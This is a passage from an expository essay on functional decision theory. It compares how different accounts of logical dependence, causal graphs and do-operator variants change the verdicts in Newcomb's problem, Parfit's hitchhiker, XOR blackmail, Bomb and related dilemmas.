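3. The procedure finds this proof while it is looking for ways to get 3, and names Med as the best option.

The proof contains no mistake. There is an equally good proof that Med leads to 1, but the procedure never gets that far down the list. The same can happen with any act that an agent provably does not take.

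A hand-drawn graph with an arrow from the program's output to the outcome would give Med its correct value of 2, because the do operator sets the output node to Med and ignores the proof that const Low returns something else. But a person has to find all the agent's copies before drawing that graph. Proof search finds them automatically but doesn't give Med the correct value. Soares and Fallenstein had no way to combine the two attempts.

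Proof search does better when the agent it evaluates is the procedure itself. Soares and Fallenstein take the argument from a 2014 report by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Suppose Peano arithmetic could prove that the procedure will not return a certain act. It could then prove that this act leads to the best outcome on the list. The procedure would find that proof in its first round, and would return the act unless it had already found such a proof for another act. But if it returned the act, Peano arithmetic would have proved something false. So either the procedure returns some other act that really leads to the best outcome, or there is no act that it provably won't return, in which case misleading proofs of this kind can't arise.

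This is a real achievement, since a follower of FDT mostly needs to evaluate her own options and not those of const Low. It also shows why certainty about one's own output is a problem, since the procedure is safe because it can't prove what it won't do. Soares and Fallenstein could not extend this protection to problems involving chance, where the agent has to average over outcomes. She would then have to condition on outputs with probability zero, as in the evidential version of FDT. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic would fail if an algorithm returned something other than its actual output, and are not sure that the question is meaningful.

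Even correct proofs can lead to a disappointing result. In the longer version of their work, Soares and Fallenstein describe a game that Slepnev proposed in 2011. A human and an agent that can simulate her each write a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human has heard only that the agent is a powerful predictor, so she writes 9 and expects it to adapt. The agent proves that she writes 9, finds that $1 is the most it can get, and writes 1. In these proofs, her choice of 9 is fixed. A theorist who drew a graph might add an arrow from the agent's policy to what the human expects of it, and an agent with that graph might hold out for $5. The description of the game does not determine whether the arrow belongs there.

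*Contaminated Worlds Theory* proposes a use for misleading proofs. If an agent supposes that FDT recommends an act it does not recommend, she can prove anything, including that 0 = 1. The essay calls such a scenario "contaminated". If she could identify and discard all the contaminated scenarios, only the act that FDT recommends would be left. The essay presents this as speculation and lists several obstacles, including that FDT has no axioms to derive anything from and that failing to prove a scenario consistent doesn't show that it is inconsistent. But the idea would face a deeper difficulty even without these obstacles, because the filter picks out whatever an algorithm returns, whether or not that is a good choice. For const Low, it would discard the scenarios with High and Med and keep the one with Low. An agent therefore can't use the filter to decide what to return.

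### Nodes for decision rules

Part of the difficulty is deciding which variables belong in the graph. In the "mechanised" graphs of MacDermott and colleagues, every ordinary variable has an additional parent called its mechanism, which fixes how the variable responds to its other parents. The mechanism of an agent's decision is her decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from her decision rule to the mechanism behind the prediction, and this replaces the "predisposition" variable in Carl's graph. An agent who follows FDT picks the decision rule d̃ that maximises

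E(U | do(D̃ = d̃))

D̃ is the node for her decision rule, and U is her utility.

MacDermott and colleagues also propose drawing the arrow to an accurate prediction from the agent's decision rule rather than from her decision. Suppose that in the transparent Newcomb problem the predictor fills box B if and only if he predicts that the agent will in fact one-box. An agent could then adopt the rule "one-box if and only if box B is empty", and every prediction about her would be wrong. If the arrow to the prediction starts at the decision, the graph also contains a loop, which Pearl's graphs don't allow, because the prediction determines what the agent sees and what she sees affects her decision. If the arrow starts at the decision rule, the loop disappears. This proposal helps someone who already knows that a prediction tracks the agent's reasoning, but not someone trying to decide whether a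 prediction based on nationality does.

On this view, defining a causal model requires specifying how to intervene on each variable and how to measure it. A follower of CDT can do this by experiment. She finds agents similar to herself who face the same problem, assigns them acts at random, and records what they observe and what they receive. She has to make the assignments from outside the system so that no predictor can foresee them. An experimenter can also assign decision rules at random instead of acts, to test a predictor on agents with different rules.

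Such experiments do not produce the arrow that FDT needs between twins, because giving one twin a new decision rule leaves the other's unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues say that people can often imagine changing how the twins' shared code compiles, but that nobody knows how to discover the effects by observation and experiment, even in principle. They write that "something like a formal theory of logical causality would be needed" to solve this.

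Until such a theory exists, they suggest using updateless EDT, in which the agent conditions on her decision rule instead of intervening on it. One can estimate the probabilities it requires by observing what happens to similar agents. They think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only in problems like the smoking lesion, which some philosophers regard as badly defined. Someone who finds Adelstein's gene-reading predictor well defined will think that more is lost by replacing FDT with updateless EDT.

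### Choosing graphs by their results

Another approach is to try different ways of building hypothetical scenarios and keep the one that works best. Topper (2020) argues in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* that this would avoid "philosophical squabbles". Under EDT, an agent who supposes that she performs an act changes a great deal of her model of the world. Under CDT she changes very little, and under FDT an amount in between. In Topper's view, since all three are attempts to maximise expected utility, we should use whichever does so most effectively.

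Topper tested this with computer simulations in which agents who earn more have more descendants. In one simulation, 3,000 agents, half following CDT and half FDT, repeatedly played the transparent Newcomb problem against a predictor who was right 99% of the time. The large prize was 10,000 and the small one 1,000. An FDT agent expects 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910 per round, and a CDT agent expects 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100. FDT agents soon took over the population. Even when every agent began with CDT, random mutations introduced FDT, which spread just as far within 200 generations. Topper then drew the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, and FDT quickly dominated in three of the first six runs.

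In another simulation, agents guess a number from 0 to 100 and try to hit two-thirds of the average guess. In the first round, a third of the agents guess at random, a third follow CDT and a third follow FDT. Each FDT agent assumes that the other FDT agents will guess the same number as she does, and arrives at 21.05, which is two-thirds of the average. The CDT agents guess 23.68 because Topper programmed them to leave one another out when estimating the average. He concedes that this treatment of CDT may be "rather shallow".

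In both simulations, Topper supplied the dependence. Topper wrote the predictor's accuracy into the code and gave followers of FDT a formula that uses it. Topper also designed them to all make the same guess, so they are right to assume that they will. The results show that acting on a real dependence can benefit an agent, but no agent had to find out whether one existed. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Topper considers finding these dependencies the biggest open problem in FDT.

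One could run a similar contest between graphs by giving agents different arrows and letting the most successful agents multiply. But the contest would select for behavior, and agents with different graphs often behave the same way. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, an FDT agent whose graph has an arrow to the prediction earns the same amount as an EDT agent with no graph. The two would earn different amounts in the smoking lesion problem, so the winner would depend on which problems the designer included and how often each came up.

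Topper also wonders whether neural networks could learn the arrows. Such networks find connections in data that no programmer specified, though some are accidental. One network that had learned to recognise dumbbells produced pictures of dumbbells with arms attached. Topper hopes that a network that could separate causes from mere correlations might also learn that several variables depend on one decision function. Kocurek also suggests that agents could learn their graphs, but says it would be more satisfying to know how an agent should judge the probability of a counterpossible. Two agents with different graphs could act alike in every training scenario, and so earn the same rewards, but act differently in a new one.

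Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, compares decision theories more formally by measuring how well each would perform if an intervention, such as an education programme, made a whole population follow it. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure is what Sjölander calls personal decision theory, which tells agents to maximise a subjective model of their own counterfactual utility. Such a measure could make contests like Topper's more rigorous, but an agent would still need to know what to put in her model.

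### Four versions of the do operator

In *Operationalizing FDT*, posted on the forum LessWrong in March, Hebbar (2026) tries to write down the whole procedure, including where the graph's arrows come from. Hebbar first assumes that the agent already has a logical graph and asks what it means to intervene on it.

The example is a problem by the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a hitchhiker is stranded in the desert. A driver who is good at predicting people will take her to town if and only if he predicts that she will pay him when they arrive. The rescue is worth 1,000 to her and paying costs her 1. She is now in town and has to decide whether to pay. The graph has an arrow from the node "does my algorithm pay?" to the node "I am in town".

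In an ordinary causal graph, everything downstream of an agent's act lies in her future, so she can't have observed it yet. But in a logical graph, she may already have observed something downstream of her output node. For example, the hitchhiker knows that she is in town. So a definition of the do operator must settle both whether to cut the arrows into the output node and whether to forget what the agent has observed downstream of it.

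| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming arrows | Option 1: cut, then condition on the output | Option 2: cut and forget, then condition on the output |
| Leave incoming arrows | Option 3: condition on the output | Option 4: forget, then condition on the output |

Suppose the driver is right 99% of the time. If the hitchhiker keeps her observation, as in options 1 and 3, paying is worth 999 and refusing is worth 1,000, so she refuses. If she forgets it, as in options 2 and 4, paying is worth 0.99 × 999, or about 989, and refusing is worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so she pays. Hebbar identifies option 3 with EDT. An agent who has not committed beforehand will pay only under option 2 or option 4.

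Options 2 and 4 differ in how they treat the facts that determine the output. Suppose an agent's algorithm pays if and only if a certain long calculation gives an even number, and a stranger will award her a prize if and only if the same calculation gives an even number. Under option 4, supposing that she pays gives her evidence that the number is even, and so that she will get the prize. Under option 2, she cuts the arrow from the calculation to her output, so supposing that she pays gives her no evidence about the prize. The two options also give different results in a logical version of XOR blackmail, and Hebbar does not choose between them.

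Yudkowsky and Soares leave observations out of equation (4) altogether. Hebbar's operator removes only those downstream of the output node, so the agent must already know which ones are downstream. If the arrow from her output to "I am in town" is missing from the graph, she will keep the observation and refuse to pay. She must also forget selectively, losing the information that she is in town while remembering how being in town depends on whether she would pay.

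### Three sources for the arrows

To explain where the arrows come from, Hebbar starts with the intuition that some logical facts cause others. For example, the fact that an agent's algorithm one-boxes seems to cause the fact that the predictor fills the box, and not the other way round. Hebbar proposes to define this kind of causation by conditional independence, the same evidence that Pearl's methods extract from data. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if learning either one gives no further information about the other once the third is known.

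The first source is the agent's uncertainty about logical facts. If she assigns probabilities to combinations of these facts, she can check which facts are conditionally independent and draw the graph accordingly. Soares and Levinstein's blue-eyed agent could use this method to rule out an arrow from her output to the prediction.

This works only while she is uncertain, since an output she is sure of no longer correlates with anything. Hebbar says an agent who is already sure knows too much. She needs to return to a state in which she didn't know the answer. Hebbar has no specific method for this, and suggests only that one might restore a saved copy of an earlier state or erase certain arguments from memory.

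The second source is a logical inductor, which provides a series of such earlier states. A logical inductor, introduced by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI in 2016, is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them day by day as it proves more theorems. One can treat the probabilities as prices in a market where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. By definition, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. The prices must therefore eventually reflect any pattern that such a trader could keep exploiting. Hebbar suggests reading the graph off the inductor's probabilities on a day before it had determined the values in question.

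Someone has to choose which day of the inductor to use. Suppose the predictor runs an obscurely written copy of the agent. On a very early day, the inductor's probabilities may not reflect any connection between the two programs, and the graph would have no arrow. On a late day, both outputs are known and the correlation is gone. The right day comes after the probabilities reflect the connection but before the outputs are known. There may be no such day if running the programs takes a second and proving them equivalent takes a year. The inductor might still give a high probability to the programs agreeing because they have agreed on other inputs, but then the arrow would rest only on that track record.

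The third source doesn't require any ignorance. Two strings of text share information if the shortest program that prints both is shorter than the combined length of the shortest programs that print each one. Hebbar applies the same idea to proofs, and counts two facts as dependent if "their shortest proofs share structure". Suppose the shortest proof of one fact takes 100 lines, the shortest proof of another takes 120, and the shortest proof of both together takes 130. The joint proof is then 90 lines shorter than the 220 it would take if the facts had nothing in common. Because people and machines can be confident of many things they can't prove, Hebbar would extend the measure to heuristic arguments, which make a statement likely without proving it.

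An agent could use this measure even after working out what her algorithm returns. The proof that it returns "one-box" and the proof that the predictor's simulation returns "one-box" would use nearly the same steps, so she would connect them. Hebbar would still want to check whether the resulting graphs match intuitive judgements about logical causation.

One of Hebbar's readers asked how the measure could represent negative dependence, where one fact makes another less likely. Another answered that having a proof of one fact can never make it harder to prove a second. That is correct, but it means the measure shows only that two facts are connected. An opponent who simulates the agent shares a great deal of proof with her, and shares just as much whether he then does the same as her or the opposite. To calculate expected utilities, the agent needs to know which of these opponents she faces,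 including what each would do if her output were different. The measure compares only proofs of true statements, so someone has to get that information from the opponent's program.

### The recipe and its first step

Hebbar combines these ideas into a recipe:

1. Write down an intuitive guess at the causal structure that connects the relevant logical facts.
2. Check whether the facts show the conditional independences that the guess implies, and revise the guess until they do. If some of the probabilities are too close to 0 or 1, go back to an earlier state or compare heuristic arguments instead.
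3. For each act, forget all observations downstream of the output node, cut the arrows into it (unless one prefers option 4), and condition on the node having that value.
4. Never update one's probabilities on observations.

The last step deals with a problem that any arrow from one output to several acts can create. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a researcher puts Beauty to sleep and tosses a fair coin. He wakes her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. Each time she wakes, he offers her a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $3 on heads. Before the experiment, the expected value of always accepting is ½ × $2 − ½ × $3 = −$0.50. Suppose that on waking she raises her probability of tails to ⅔, because tails leads to twice as many wakings, and also recognises that her output settles both bets. Accepting now seems to be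 worth ⅔ × $2 − ⅓ × $3, or about $0.33, so she takes a losing bet. She has counted the second waking twice, once in her probability and once in her winnings.

If she never updates on being awake, she avoids the mistake. But Hebbar still lets her learn from logical arguments, so she has to distinguish those from observations. She may update on a sum she works out in her head, but not on one she reads off a calculator. Hebbar calls this boundary "arbitrary and ugly" and doesn't know whether there is a better one.

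Hebbar acknowledges that a proper formalisation would not need the first step, and describes the recipe as closer to how one would analyse a decision problem in practice. The second step still improves on drawing graphs entirely by hand, because it can rule out a guess. It also offers a way to handle an agent who is certain of her own output, which Soares and Levinstein's suggestion of reading dependencies off conditional probabilities does not. How much the first step matters depends on how many different guesses can pass the second.

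### Several graphs for one set of independences

In Newcomb's problem, more than one graph fits the same correlations. For an agent who doesn't yet know what her algorithm will return, her act and the prediction are correlated, but they are independent given the algorithm's output. This pattern fits a graph with arrows from the output to both the act and the prediction. It also fits a chain that runs from the prediction to the output and on to the act.

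The do operator leads to opposite choices in these two graphs. The first is Fiona's graph, so the agent one-boxes. In the chain, the operator cuts the arrow from the prediction to the output, so the prediction stays fixed and she two-boxes. Option 4 doesn't cut the arrow, so an agent with no observations to forget conditions on her output and gets the same answer from any two graphs that represent the same probabilities. When she has made observations, the direction of the arrows matters under option 4 too, because it determines what she forgets.

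Hebbar discusses the problem in two footnotes. In one, Hebbar cares about only one part of causality, the rules of conditional independence, and says these should be enough to make logical causation usable. This is hard to reconcile with option 2, under which two graphs with the same independences can lead to different choices. In the other footnote, Hebbar calls the problem the biggest obstacle to the proposal, but replies that real causal graphs contain a great many variables, so if one thing doesn't cause another, some further dependence would probably prove it.

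Additional variables can help determine the direction of the arrows. Suppose the predictor's scanner occasionally misreads people, and whether it misreads the agent is independent of her output. Given a prediction of "one-box", however, a misreading would make it more likely that her output is "two-box". By Pearl's rule for such patterns, both arrows must point into the prediction, which rules out the chain.

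A hidden common cause, such as a gene that influences both the output and the prediction, would produce the same pattern. To rule that out, the agent needs another fact that influences her output and can affect the prediction only through that output, such as a lemma (a minor mathematical result) that her reasoning relies on. If learning the lemma changes what she expects the predictor to have done, but makes no further difference once she knows her output, then the influence passes through her output. A predictor who only shares some of her reasoning might rely on the same lemma independently, and would then fail this test.

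So an agent with enough uncertain facts to compare could sometimes establish the arrow without guessing. She can't if she is certain that the prediction matches her output. The two variables then have the same value in every case she considers possible, and exchanging them leaves all her probabilities unchanged, so no test of independence could show which is upstream. Comparing the lengths of proofs wouldn't show it either, since the overlap between two proofs is the same in both directions. The arrow from "my algorithm one-boxes" to "the predictor fills the box" is Hebbar's leading example of logical causation, and against a perfect predictor its direction has to come from the intuitive guess in the first step.

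## How the verdicts change with the account of dependence

An agent who reverses that arrow takes both boxes even when the predictor is perfect. Other choices about the graph and the operator she applies to it change FDT's advice in other problems.

Two of the cases below are versions of Newcomb's problem. In one, the predictor runs an exact simulation of the agent. In the other, he checks for a gene that is common among two-boxers and fills box B for people without the gene. The near-twin dilemma has the same payoffs as the twin prisoner's dilemma, but the other player's algorithm only resembles the agent's.

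In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver asks for $1,000 and detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left in the desert would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. Followers of CDT and EDT see nothing to gain by paying once they are in the city. They know this in advance, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver nearly always leaves them behind.

*Operationalizing FDT* describes a logical version of XOR blackmail in which the agent finds a proof instead of receiving a letter. The proof, which she finds early in life, shows that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. She must decide whether to burn the money, even though burning it does nothing to keep her alive.

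Brackets in the table mark verdicts that follow from an account but that neither its supporters nor its critics have stated. "Open" means that the account does not settle the case. The last four rows are Hebbar's four do operators, which differ in whether they cut the arrows into the output node and whether they discard observations downstream of it. The verdicts in those rows are based on the assumptions that anything influencing the agent's choice, such as the gene, has an arrow into her output node and that she doesn't yet know what her algorithm returns.

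| | Newcomb, simulator | Newcomb, gene-reader | Near-twin dilemma | Smoking lesion | Parfit's hitchhiker | XOR blackmail | Logical XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows only to exact copies | one box | both boxes | defect | (smoke) | open | (refuse) | (keep $10) |
| Arrows to anything that models the algorithm | one box | both boxes | cooperate | smoke | pay | refuse | (keep $10) |
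| Conditioning on the output, before any observation | one box | one box | cooperate | refrain | (pay) | (refuse) | open |
| Possible-agent reading | one box | (both boxes) | open | smoke | (pay) | (refuse) | (keep $10) |
| Cut arrows, keep observations | (one box) | (both boxes) | defect | (smoke) | refuse | (pay) | (keep $10) |
| Cut arrows, forget observations | (one box) | (both boxes) | defect | (smoke) | pay | (refuse) | keep $10 |
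| Keep arrows, keep observations | one box | (one box) | cooperate | (refrain) | refuse | pay | (burn $10) |
| Keep arrows, forget observations | (one box) | (one box) | cooperate | (refrain) | pay | (refuse) | burn $10 |

### Why the contested verdicts differ

Every account recommends taking one box when the predictor simulates the agent exactly. The accounts diverge when the simulation is only approximate. In that case, *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* points out, it matters what the predictor is approximating. If she and the agent are both approximating an ideal reasoner, neither computation is downstream of the other. If she is approximating the agent, her result is downstream of the agent's, and there is a good case for an arrow from the agent's computation to hers.

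The verdict on the gene-reader depends on what the gene does. If it only inclines people to take both boxes, an agent who conditions takes one box, as in Adelstein's example, while an agent who cuts the arrow from the gene to her output takes both. Suppose instead that the gene makes people follow FDT and the predictor learned how carriers choose by watching earlier players. Those players ran the agent's algorithm on the same inputs, so what the predictor learned depends on what that algorithm returns. Even an agent who draws arrows only to exact copies should then take one box.

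In the near-twin dilemma, Soares and Levinstein have the agent cooperate with a twin who runs "a close approximation" of her algorithm. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* objects that they give no reason why a close approximation is enough. It argues that real agents can only approximate an ideal theory, using random sampling, planning shortcuts and whatever computing power they have, and that two agents will do this differently. The graph therefore needs a node for the ideal theory, with arrows to a separate node for each agent's approximation. An agent who cuts the arrows into her own node defects, because setting that node doesn't change her twin's. An agent who conditions on her choice cooperates, because it is evidence of what the ideal theory recommends, and therefore of what her twin will do.

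According to the essay, the agents would fail to cooperate if each instead chose as if she were setting the ideal theory's node. Each would expect the other to imagine following the ideal theory and so to cooperate, and would defect to take advantage of that. On the possible-agent reading, the verdict is open because, as with ordinary twins, it depends on how far back the agent's supposition goes.

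Hebbar finds the smoking lesion "extremely confusing" and takes no position on whether an agent who conditions would smoke. The bracketed verdicts assume that the agent is ignorant of her own desires. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* rejects this version of the problem. It holds that the agent should smoke if she can notice her craving, and that smoking is not really a choice if she can't.

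If an agent draws arrows only to exact copies, whether she should pay the hitchhiker's driver seems to depend on how she predicted her own choice. The driver only detects lies, and her promise to pay is honest only if she expects to keep it. If she formed that expectation by running her algorithm on the input "I am in the city", there was an exact copy in her own head in the desert, and ordinary causes carried its result to the driver. If she used a rule of thumb instead, there was no copy, and it seems she should refuse to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that she can foresee her choice, but they don't say how.

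In ordinary XOR blackmail, the verdict depends on whether the agent keeps the information that the letter has come. In the logical version, forgetting downstream observations doesn't help, because the proof isn't one of them. If one long calculation determines both whether the agent burns the money and whether she lives, her choice depends on how she treats the arrow from that calculation to her output. She burns the money if she keeps the arrow, because she then treats burning it as evidence that she will live, but not if she cuts the arrow.

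The verdict in the third row is open here because conditioning before any observation doesn't specify whether the agent also sets aside what she has proved. If she judges as she would have before finding the proof, she keeps her $10. Hebbar also doubts that anyone could get into this position. An agent who never updates on observations would have to establish the connection by pure logic. It is hard to see how she could do that if burning the money has no effect on her death.

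With these graphs, the two choices about the operator affect different problems. Cutting incoming arrows changes what the agent does about the gene-reader, the near-twin, the lesion and the logical blackmail, while forgetting observations changes what she does about the hitchhiker's debt and the ordinary blackmail letter.

### How confident an agent must be in an arrow

An agent who is unsure whether an arrow exists can weight each graph by her confidence in it. In Newcomb's problem, let r be the probability that the prediction depends on her output node. One-boxing gains $979,000 if it does and loses $1,000 if it doesn't. She should one-box if

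r × $979,000 > (1 − r) × $1,000

which is true when r is above 1/980, or about 0.1%. In the near-twin dilemma, if the arrow would make the two acts match exactly, the threshold is 0.1%, as it was for the arrow to an exact copy.

The thresholds are this low because the prizes are a thousand times larger than the cost of trying for them. Let L be the amount in the transparent box, M the prize in the opaque one, and a the predictor's accuracy when the arrow exists. The threshold is

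L / ((2a − 1) × M)

In Adelstein's version, L is $1,000 and M is $2,000, so even with a perfect predictor the agent must be more than 50% confident in the arrow. This threshold rises to 62.5% if the predictor is 90% accurate, and if the predictor is only 75% accurate, no degree of confidence is enough. A prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 also has a threshold of 50%, because cooperating gains 1 if the acts must match and loses 1 if they are independent.

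Thresholds also rise when an agent's payoff depends on several arrows at once. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten agents who can each spend $1,000 to vote, and who each receive $1,000,000 if all ten vote. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a group of FDT followers will all vote. Suppose that, for one of these agents, each of the other nine has an independent probability p of running the same algorithm as her, and otherwise doesn't vote. She should vote if p⁹ is above 0.001, which requires p to be above about 46%.

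*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* argues that, because there are so many ways to approximate the ideal theory, the chance that two agents do it in exactly the same way is too small to justify cooperation. But as these figures show, the chance required depends on the payoffs. At the usual stakes, one in a thousand is enough, and two people who run the same software would easily exceed that. Two programs by different developers might not, and they would almost certainly fall short of the chance required at payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

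Adelstein's objection that FDT does not address inexact predictors is therefore weak at the usual stakes but much stronger at the stakes he uses, where the agent must know whether r is above or below one half.

Averaging over graphs also smooths out MacAskill's sudden switches, provided r changes gradually along his series. Where the agent's choice changes depends on the amounts of money at stake. The change comes close to the lesion case at the usual stakes, and it comes at the case where r is one half in Adelstein's version.

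All these calculations assume that there is a fact about whether the prediction depends on the output. They also leave out perverse arrows, under which box B is probably full if the agent's algorithm two-boxes and probably empty if it one-boxes. Let s be the probability of a perverse arrow. The agent should then one-box only if r, the probability of the usual arrow, exceeds s by more than 1/980, or about 0.1%. If r is 0.2% and s is 0.15%, she should take both boxes. A predictor's good record makes s negligible. A stranger whose reasoning vaguely resembles the agent's has no such record, so it is much less obvious that r exceeds s by enough.

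### The hitchhiker's debt and MacAskill's bomb

If the hitchhiker keeps the information that she is in the city, no value of r is high enough to make her pay. If she forgets it, and the arrow to the driver's judgement exists, paying has an expected cost of $10,990 and refusing has one of $990,000. She should then pay even if r is only just over 0.1%. Paying therefore requires both the arrow and an operator that discards the information, and arguments about which arrows belong in the graph can't establish that the operator discards it.

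In Parfit's hitchhiker, Yudkowsky and Soares keep the agent from holding her presence in the city fixed by leaving observations out of equation (4). On Kocurek's possible-agent reading, she doesn't hold it fixed because she supposes that she had been a different kind of agent all along, in which case the driver would probably have left her behind.

The verdict in Bomb, MacAskill's best-known counterexample, depends on the same choice. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. The predictor's error rate was one in a trillion trillion. The predictor left a note saying that she had predicted Right, so the bomb is in Left. Nobody else is alive, and the agent will never face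 another predictor.

According to equation (4), the agent should take Left, because if her algorithm returns "Left", the chance of a bomb is one in a trillion trillion, and she saves $100. If she instead treats what she has seen as given, she should take Right, whatever arrows her graph contains. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must obey a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the outcome of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff.

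Demski replies that choosing Left is optimal by the probabilities that define the problem. The story implies that the agent could have found no bomb, so he insists on counting the outcomes where that happens too. He thinks anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite process that puts agents into it, and should judge the agents by how they do across that whole process. This is a reason to use the agent's earlier probabilities, but it has no bearing on which arrows to draw in the graph.

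Adelstein describes a case with the same structure as the hitchhiker's problem, but with a greater sacrifice and a longer delay. A predictor works out with 99.9% accuracy whether a sleeping agent would painfully cut off her own leg thirty years after waking, and wakes her only if she would. Anyone who argues that the hitchhiker should pay because the driver would otherwise have left her behind has to explain why the sleeper should keep her leg.

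Forgetting is necessary for choosing Left but not sufficient. One of MacAskill's readers pointed out that the story doesn't specify what the simulation sees. If it sees no bomb in Left, it will take Left, and an agent who does see a bomb knows that the predictor has made a mistake. The prediction then depends on what her algorithm returns when there is no bomb, not on what it returns now, so she should take Right even if she forgets.

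Doubt about the arrow from the agent's output to the prediction also weakens the case for taking Left, although it barely weakens the case for one-boxing. Suppose that the agent values her life at $10 million, has credence r that the arrow exists, and thinks that without it there would be an even chance of a bomb. Even if she ignores what she has seen, Left has an expected cost of (1 − r) × $5 million, leaving aside the tiny chance of a predictor error, while Right costs $100. She should therefore take Left only if r is above 99.998%. A follower of FDT who is only 99% sure that the prediction depends on her output will take Right and survive.

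### Whether followers of FDT earn more

Yudkowsky and Soares think their strongest argument is that followers of FDT end up with more utility, writing that "utility has primacy". But an agent can't use equation (4) until someone supplies a graph, and her earnings depend on that graph. In Newcomb's problem, Fiona earns $990,000 on average if her graph has an arrow to the prediction and $11,000 if it doesn't, though she follows FDT in both cases. The argument is therefore about FDT combined with an accurate graph, as Yudkowsky and Soares recognise when they stipulate that their agents' models are accurate.

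To test that claim, we need a way to recognise an accurate graph without first checking which act earns the most. We have one for exact copies. *Operationalizing FDT* describes a problem in which someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances and lets each copy press a button. The agent receives $1,000 if at least two copies press, and loses $1 for each copy that does. All three must do the same thing, so a follower of FDT presses and receives $997. A follower of CDT expects the other copies not to press, so it doesn't press either, to avoid losing $1, and gets nothing. Here a proof that the copies act alike justifies the graph's arrows, so FDT's higher earnings are evidence in its favour.

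For a near-twin or a shrewd psychologist, no comparable proof exists. Often the main reason to draw an arrow is that agents who act on it do well. If doing well is also what makes a graph accurate, then FDT with an accurate graph does well by definition, and its success is no evidence for the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares drew the graphs for their examples knowing which acts they favoured. The graphs may still be right, and the missing arrow to the lesion has an independent justification, since nothing about the lesion involves the agent's reasoning. But the examples can't show that an agent who had to draw her own graph would earn more than her rivals.

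Adelstein argues that followers of EDT do better than other people in the smoking lesion problem, because they smoke less and smokers tend to be less healthy. This would be true only if the lesion made people less likely to follow EDT. If the lesion and the choice of theory are unrelated, followers of EDT get cancer as often as everyone else and miss the pleasure of smoking.

Decision theorists also disagree about which agents to compare. Schwarz points out that among agents who already see a full transparent box or hold a blackmail letter, those who follow CDT do better. Those who follow FDT do better only if one also counts how often each kind of agent gets into each situation. Demski would measure success by expected utility under the agent's prior. MacAskill objects that this would require someone whose prior favoured avocado sandwiches to choose avocado even after learning that she prefers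 hummus. Demski answers that the best policy under her prior is to take whichever sandwich she turns out to like. That answers the objection, but a causal decision theorist can still ask why an agent who sees the million should care what her prior favoured. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, which is sympathetic to theories of this family, accepts that no neutral measure of performance exists.

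#### Fair problems

Any decision theory can lose in some possible world, since someone might punish people for following it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore restrict their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They report that they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, and admit that they have no formal definition of fairness.

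Schwarz asks what "depends" means in the definition of fairness. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do best. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff also depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't affect. He can see a reading on which FDT does well in many fair problems, but thinks it is "tailored to FDT". The definition of fairness therefore lacks the same account of dependence that the graph lacks, since one can't tell whether an outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour without knowing which arrows leave her output node.

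In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz proposes a test case called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as in the original problem, but a demon has filled the opaque one if and only if she worked out that the agent would two-box in the original. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge. Those who would two-box in the original get $1,001,000, and those who would one-box get $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases because the payoff depends on behaviour in a different problem. Schwarz sees no reason to call this demon less fair than Newcomb's predictor.

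*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* excludes the Revenge for a different reason. The demon can make a follower of FDT lose only by simulating her while she falsely believes that she is in the original problem. If one allows such deception, no theory wins overall, because an equally simple problem rewards people who would one-box in the original.

A follower of FDT could also deal with the demon by including her in the graph. Suppose that the agent faces the original problem today and has a probability w of meeting the demon later, and that the demon is right 99% of the time. If the graph has an arrow from today's output to the demon's decision, one-boxing gains $979,000 today and has an expected cost of w × $980,000 later. The agent should therefore one-box today unless w is above 99.9%. If the agent expected to meet several such demons, two-boxing today would be better. So the Revenge defeats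 agents whose graphs leave the demon out, and FDT probably does not need to be restricted to fair problems to handle it.

Schwarz's Procreation case is harder to dismiss. With the same values as before, if an agent's graph has an arrow to her father's choice and she is certain that the two choices match, she has children and gets 40. A follower of CDT with the same father stays childless and gets 100.

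Heighn, a defender of FDT, calls the problem unfair to FDT. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* replies that people who follow CDT in this situation are better off. One of Schwarz's readers denied that the father's choice could have been the same, because the father's own existence did not depend on it in the way his child's does. Schwarz answered that the agent needs only some reason to believe it was, and asked for a proper application of FDT instead of "hand-wavy remarks about entanglement".

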